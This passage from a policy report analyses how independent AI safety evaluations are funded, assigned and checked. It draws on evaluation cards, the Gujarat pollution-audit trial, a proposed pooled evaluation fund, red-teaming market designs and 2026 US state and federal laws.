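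Disclosing what a test omits is one of the few designs already in use. About a third of the benchmarks in the review state their omissions, and METR has promised to describe the limits of its work at Anthropic. The effect of disclosure on coverage is unknown, and someone still has to pay to fill the gaps it reveals. Yu and colleagues also worry that companies could use severity scales and safety margins as "compliance theater", which looks rigorous without making anyone safer.

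### Standard reporting cards

Reporting cards present test results in a common format. The most developed system is that of Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. For each result, a card shows four things:

- whether others have enough information to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
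- whether the developer or a third party reported the result
- whether scores from different sources are comparable

The system gives no grades and sets no pass marks. Readers can choose a plain-language summary or a more technical view.

For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. This suggests that independent retests could be valuable even when they use an existing benchmark, although different test settings may explain many of the differences.

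The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation. This figure is low partly because the system found matching records in its main source of benchmark documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks' cards linked to a preregistered plan.

Software collects most of the information, because evaluators have rarely filled in earlier forms by hand. This means less work for evaluators and more for the people who maintain the system. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete form doesn't show whether a test was rigorous, so an evaluator could fill in every field for a weak test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, may also have a loophole, because for some criteria it accepts a general statement about a group of tests in place of details about each one.

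The cards are already in use, but they describe published results, so they have no results for risks nobody has tested. To measure coverage, a reader would have to compare a model's cards with a separate list of known risks.

### Common protocols

A common protocol tells evaluators how to run a test so that others can compare the results. The most relevant example is *Best Practice* (2026), by the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude, and keep scoring rules and graders the same across models and versions. Otherwise, a change of grader could look like a change in the model on a retest. Evaluators may still adapt prompts to each model to bring out its best performance.

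The protocol covers existing tests that software can grade, mainly tests of capability. It doesn't cover red teaming, AI agents, propensity tests, expert assessments, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Testing for many known risks requires one of those methods.

The network warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A protocol limited to automatically graded tests could have the same effect if clients treated it as a complete standard. An evaluator could follow every step of the protocol and still choose only easy or popular benchmarks.

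Evaluators would pay for the extra checks, which include comparing the software's grades with human judgements. The network expects many third parties to be short of resources and leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests are acceptable. The guidance is voluntary, and it is too early to tell whether evaluators will follow it or cover more risks as a result.

### Separate scores for known and new risks

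A single count of the failures an evaluator finds can hide gaps in its coverage of known risks. Suppose one evaluator tests nine of ten known risks and finds no new kinds of failure, while another tests three and finds two new kinds. If both report the same number of failures, readers might rank them equally, even though the second left seven known risks untested.

Gaikwad suggests two separate scores, one for how efficiently testers search a stated list of harms and one for how quickly they discover kinds of harm that aren't on it. To find new kinds, Gaikwad wants evaluators whose languages and experience differ from the developers'.

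Gaikwad's main precedent comes from cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged a system's security mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation or human error. Outsiders later found attacks that the mathematicians hadn't considered, such as working out a secret key from how long a device takes to do a calculation. Better mathematical tests alone would have missed these weaknesses.

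Some organization would have to maintain the list of known harms and decide whether each discovery was new, and it would bear much of the cost. Evaluators could game the second score by dividing one failure into several supposedly new ones, or by leaving an obvious harm off the list and reporting it later as a discovery. They would have less opportunity if an independent body kept the list. The two scores are Gaikwad's proposal, and there is no published trial of them.

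Separate scores would reward new discoveries too only if funders and clients cared about both scores. Gaikwad points out that the US Food and Drug Administration kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, and that a new official guideline, not goodwill, changed this. Gaikwad therefore wants new benchmarks to always have to state their coverage, and evaluators outside the West to receive regular funding.

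## Market structures that change who pays, who chooses and what must be tested

Even with better test designs, the developer still hires the evaluator. Other proposals would have someone else choose the evaluator and control the payment. The best field evidence that this makes evaluators more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured a fixed list of air and water pollutants, and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of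 a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

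- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

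Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old rules, without warning the factories' auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these factories falsely showed that the factory was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported higher pollution at factories under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Pollution itself fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten. Honest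 reports probably reduced pollution because factories expected the regulator to act on them.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, a factory can still bribe them. If someone rechecks their work but factories still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win business. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

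The trial's figures suggest that accuracy pay wasn't enough by itself. Taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 rupees, but the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500. An auditor who invented every reading and landed in the bottom group would still have made 8,500 rupees more than an honest auditor on the highest pay. Auditors probably also feared that the regulator would strike them off or that the scheme would drop them. A similar scheme for AI would therefore need a credible threat to exclude bad evaluators, as well as a fair fee.

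### How far the result carries over to AI

The regulator fixed the list of pollutants in advance, so an auditor couldn't neglect one that was dull or inconvenient. The trial therefore shows how to get honest reports on a known list of risks, but not how to get evaluators to choose the right risks.

Rechecking an AI evaluation would be easier in one way than rechecking a factory's emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model for a second evaluator to test. But results depend heavily on the tester's skill. If a strong red team finds a jailbreak and the rechecker can't, a rule that pays evaluators for agreeing with the rechecker would penalise the better evaluator. An overseer could avoid this by asking the rechecker to reproduce the reported failure from the red team's notes. Finding a failure that the red team missed would still require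 a rechecker at least as skilled.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked on the sampled factories, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. AI evaluators are much scarcer. If only two can test an unreleased model for biological misuse, assigning one at random won't achieve much, especially if only one is available.

The source of the money also differed, because the researchers raised the pool themselves and factories under the new rules didn't pay for their audits. The trial shows that auditors become more honest when their clients stop paying them, but not that an industry would accept a compulsory fee or that a body funded by such fees would stay independent. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

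### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar et al., November 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI. The plan would replace the issuer-pays arrangement, which Kalkar et al. blame for inflated credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, with a fund that developers must pay into by law.

Developers would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on the number of model families, how much the models change and how complex the assessment is. Companies that use AI built by others would contribute later, as the system grew to cover them. Kalkar and her co-authors justify the charge with the old argument from the economics of safety that companies creating a risk usually know the most about it but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it.

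An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), what kinds of work each may do, and whether they keep that status. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators could take part in governing the administrator, and a public authority would approve its budget.

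The administrator would divide the money among five accounts.

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations, matched to the expertise and monitoring they need |
| Protected reserve | Replication, retesting and the response to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for training, tests of evaluators' skills, reusable methods and better access to information |
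| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing findings from across the field |
| Administration and oversight | The registry of evaluators, assignments, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews |

The protected reserve matters most for retests, because neither the companies that fund it nor the original evaluator could veto its use. But the administrator would release the money only in response to documented evidence or risk, such as an incident. The core verification account would have to cover routine retests of models without such evidence or risk. The plan doesn't say how much each account should receive, so the reserve could be large or token.

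Evaluators would compete for assignments by submitting a plan that specifies the question, the system version, the people affected and the methods. A committee would reject bidders without the necessary skill or security before comparing prices. This would reduce the risk that evaluators win work by running fewer tests. If several bidders qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold an open competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't ask for a more lenient one.

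Evaluators would receive payment when they reach milestones, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The second rule is consistent with the vigilant-incentives model, in which bounties for catches can drive out good auditors. The oversight body would also review a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and could lose its licence after repeated failures. These reviews would do the job that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

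### The ban on selling advice

An evaluator in this system couldn't sell advice or help with fixing faults to the companies it evaluates. This rule would follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Without it, an evaluator might go easy on a developer in the hope of a larger consulting contract.

A ban on advising the evaluated company might not apply to Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, for example, because that business sells its advice to third parties. Accenture still profits when customers trust Anthropic's models, so a rule would need to cover shared commercial interests as well as consulting fees.

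### Where the precedents fall short

None of the examples that Kalkar and her co-authors cite combines all the parts of their plan. In the United States, fees from listed companies and brokers fund a board that oversees financial auditors, but the companies still pay for their own audits. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but they are still responsible for running the trials. An AI developer that ran its own safety tests and paid a public agency to check them would resemble both arrangements more closely than the plan does.

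The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry, but committees separate from its funders review its projects. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract, but Meta decides whether to refill the trust. A compulsory fee would prevent the funding from depending on the company's choice.

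Compulsory fees bring a different risk of capture. Developers can lobby the legislators who set the terms to keep the fund small or its remit narrow, without ever contacting an evaluator. A fund would also concentrate choices that several companies and donors now make separately. If the fund's committee undervalued a risk, no evaluator that relied on the fund could afford to study it, so academics and donors outside the system would remain useful.

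The plan also depends on many institutions. Besides the oversight body and the administrator, it needs organisations to certify individual evaluators and validate methods, an authority to settle disputes over access, and panels of evaluators to review contested findings. Kalkar and her co-authors acknowledge that many of these don't exist yet and would phase in the requirements. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators, at least until training programmes produced more people. Two of the four co-authors organise a project that builds shared evaluation methods, the kind of work the third account would support.

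### What the fund leaves undecided

A fund of this kind mainly addresses leniency. Its effect on coverage depends on what the committee asks evaluators to test. The invented AI assistant's 30 evaluations cover three of eight known risks. If a fund had assigned and paid for the same evaluations, readers could trust the results more, but the other five risks would still lack adequate tests.

Kalkar and her co-authors would have legislators define which risks and uses require an independent check, and standards bodies define what evaluators check against. This would prevent evaluators from choosing tests that suit their reputations, but it would move the problem to the people who write the requirements. Standards bodies could also fall behind. By one count the co-authors cite, leading developers release a new model about every two months, which leaves little time to agree on a standard for each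 new ability. The co-authors also worry that evaluation will become a commodity of quick checklists with little scientific value.

Some of their other rules would improve coverage more directly. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't earn a clean result by withholding documents. Each report would separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess. If a developer refused a request for information, an independent authority would make the final decision.

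Public-sector audits show why someone needs that power. When Michigan's state auditors asked the Unemployment Insurance Agency for data about its automated system, the agency depended on an outside contractor to produce it. The data wasn't credible, complete or timely, which hampered later audits. A neutral evaluator with a guaranteed fee would have had the same trouble.

### A market for red teaming

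Rehse, Valet and Walter, the economists who later ran the novelty-pay experiments, proposed a different market in April 2024, when the European Union was preparing rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. In their paper, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a developer hires an independent organiser, who recruits two separate groups. Red teamers try to produce unwanted behaviour, and validators check whether each result is unwanted in the setting under test and how severe it is. For example, a made-up story is harmless in a tool for novelists but not in one that reports political news.

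Separating red teamers from the validators who judge their results is useful because red teamers often judge their own success, which makes it risky to pay them by results. An organiser could pay validators a fee that doesn't depend on their verdicts. Rehse and colleagues also propose measuring how much effort, in money or skill, testers need to make the model misbehave. Suppose it takes $500 of testers' time to get harmful medical advice from version 2 of a model and $4,000 to get it from version 3. This makes a retest informative even when testers succeed both times, and it suits a known risk better than a single pass or fail.

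The payment rule, however, gives red teamers less reason to recheck known risks, because they earn more for failures that are harmful and new. A tester who shows that an old jailbreak still works would earn less, and one who shows that it no longer works would earn nothing. The proposal also predates the experiments, where the version of the rule that researchers tested reduced harm scores without making the model's replies more novel.

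The developer would pay for all this, as companies pay for their financial audits. Rehse and colleagues argue that the cost would encourage developers to test well beforehand, since a safer model would have fewer failures to reward. They suggest subsidies for small companies. But if developers could also choose the organiser, they would save money by choosing one whose testers found little, which would add to the usual reasons to prefer a lenient evaluator. Assigning organisers at random would remove that choice. A fee that didn't rise with the number of failures would remove the saving, but also the encouragement to test early.

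A law could require such red teaming before release and at regular intervals afterwards, but someone would still have to decide which settings and behaviours to include. If testers checked only whether a chatbot provides weapons recipes, the market could work perfectly without revealing how the chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

### Minimum conditions that evaluators set for themselves

Evaluators can also improve their position without a new fund or market. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, updated in December 2025, lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including time, access to a system's intermediate states and personal conflicts of interest. Under the standard, people who own shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not evaluate it. Kalkar and her co-authors adopt that rule and see growing agreement on such conditions.

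If developers accepted these conditions, evaluations would go deeper and conflicts would be easier to spot, at little public cost. A small evaluator could also cite the conditions when a client offered it four days with a model. But they are voluntary, so a developer can decline them or look for a less demanding evaluator. An agreement among evaluators works only if most of those with the necessary skills refuse to accept weaker terms. The conditions also apply only to evaluations that someone has already decided to run, so they don't help with risks that nobody has commissioned a test for.

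### Governments as evaluators

Governments could do the testing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They split an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses only the auditors.

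Public bodies tended to do more when the information was sensitive, checking companies' claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies. Advanced AI fits this description well. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need a full or partial view of a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of companies' security and governance, under public supervision. Stein and colleagues suggest funding the system with public money and industry fees.

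Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison shows what governments do in those industries but not whether government audits work better. A system could be common because it protects the public, or because an agency took on the job decades ago and kept it.

A public institute doesn't need a developer's fee, which removes one reason to be lenient. It may still need the developer's cooperation, so Stein and colleagues want regulators to guarantee access. They also estimate that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might each need hundreds of auditors, as in nuclear safety. That is several times METR's whole staff, and an institute would have to compete with METR's salaries to recruit them. Kalkar and her co-authors suggest that a body outside government might avoid official salary caps and sudden changes in politics and budgets.

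Politics can also shape which risks an institute tests. A new minister may care about hacking and regard bias as a distraction, or the reverse. Unlike a private client, a minister answers to voters, who can object to gaps in testing if they know about them. A public list of what the institute has and hasn't tested would help voters see those gaps.

Governments and private evaluators can work together. In a study of independent verification that Virginia commissioned in 2026, survey respondents rated private verifiers combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. These ratings reflect respondents' expectations and don't measure how many harms either approach would catch.

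### What the laws and agreements require

American laws differ widely on all of these questions. The table shows the main measures as of October 2026. A dash means that neither the law's text nor the overview by Kalkar et al. gives a rule on that point.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Risks that evaluators must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026, voluntary for companies | The company, if it wants one | The company may pay | No list, and evaluators propose their own methods |
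| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | — | — | — |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, voluntary pilot | The state approves up to five evaluators | — | Those in standards set by the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, audits from 2028 | The developer retains an auditor | — | Catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | The government licenses evaluators | — | Catastrophic risks |
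| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | The company | The company | No binding list |

### California's register of evaluators

SB 813 creates an official status for evaluators but does not require anyone to use them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating evaluators as IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An evaluator may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. OpenAI says it already pays evaluators on those terms, so the law would do little to change the incentives that come from wanting the next contract.

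The law has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment or rechecks. The agency must consider conflicts of interest and misleading reports when it decides whether to suspend an evaluator, but it does not have to repeat any tests. Evaluators must tell the state each year about changes in their funding. They may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

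An earlier draft would have required certifying bodies to submit plans for reducing specific dangers, including hacking, weapons of mass destruction, malicious persuasion and models that act autonomously or escape. It would also have given companies with certified models a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The final version contains neither provision, according to CalMatters, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

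Removing the presumption made a certificate worth less in court, which weakened the incentive to shop for a lenient evaluator but also the incentive to hire one at all. Removing the list of dangers gave evaluators more freedom to look at everyday harms, but nobody now has a duty to test for anything specific. The working groups that will help develop the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the technology, but they benefit from criteria that are easy to satisfy.

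AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029. A registry helps clients avoid unqualified or dishonest auditors, but registration alone doesn't direct anyone's attention to neglected risks.

### Connecticut's and Ohio's choice of risks

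Connecticut's pilot programme comes closer to setting a test agenda, because the state writes the standards. Companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That gives them a reason to take part, but it also makes lenient evaluators more attractive to them, as California's earlier draft would have done. Common standards limit how lenient an evaluator can be if they describe the tests in enough detail and someone checks the evaluator's work.

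A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would license evaluators to assess whichever risks they choose. The state could revoke a licence if the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But evaluators would remain free, as they are now, to choose risks based on what clients will pay for and what attracts public attention.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois goes furthest in requiring tests. Its yearly audits would make it hard for an evaluator to stop testing for catastrophic risks just because those risks had become familiar. The law requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but it doesn't name a body to approve them. Its effect will depend heavily on how strictly officials or courts interpret "financially independent". If the phrase means only that an auditor may not own shares in a developer, developers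 could continue to pay their own evaluators. If it rules out firms that depend on developers' fees, many specialist evaluators might not qualify.

A yearly audit may also miss models released between audits. If a developer released a new model every two months, an audit that tested a single version would cover about one release in six. The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, which would cover about one release in three at the same pace. Auditors could reduce this problem by checking how a company tests and monitors all its models, but they would then rely more on evidence the company produced.

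Under the federal bill, the Department of Commerce would license the evaluators, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop testing frameworks and standards. Licensing can keep out evaluators who fall below a minimum standard, but if developers could choose among the rest, they could still pick the most lenient. The Gujarat auditors were all certified, and the regulator could decertify them, yet many filed false readings until the other rules changed.

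A separate discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license evaluators for twice-yearly audits of catastrophic risk. CAISI also tests models itself, so it might end up judging organisations whose work it competes with or relies on. Kalkar and her co-authors argue that a licensing body should not run evaluations, to avoid this conflict. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. The lawsuit protection might attract more firms to a field that needs them, but it would remove one of the few penalties for carelessly missing a known failure.

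### The White House accord

Kalkar and her co-authors see the voluntary accord, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as an endorsement of the present issuer-pays system. The pledge may bring in companies that have rarely invited outsiders. It could also help them argue that binding rules are unnecessary. A company that hired one evaluator for one narrow question could claim to have kept the pledge.

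### When a required list leaves no room for discovery

Any law that names the risks to test will take up evaluators' time. If a law required all ten retests from the hypothetical evaluator with 100 staff-days, the evaluator would be 20 days short of the time it needs for a new study. A harm that was not on any list could then go unnoticed until it hurt someone.

Paying for another 20 days would solve the problem only if the evaluator could find more skilled people, and each one it hired might come from another evaluator that was already short of staff. The cheap screening tests described earlier would reduce the demand for skilled staff. Legislators could also update the list of required tests every year, removing any that no longer separate good models from bad ones.

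The pooled fund could pay different evaluators for the two kinds of work, so that a retesting team never had to choose between a routine check and a more interesting study. Its five accounts cover retests, new methods and incident response, but none is specifically for an open-ended search for new risks. Evaluators could explore within an assignment, but would have to report those findings separately from the planned tests. The bidding process requires a system and a question in advance, so it wouldn't suit a study that began without them. To pay for such studies, the administrator would need a sixth account with its own committee and looser requirements for study plans.
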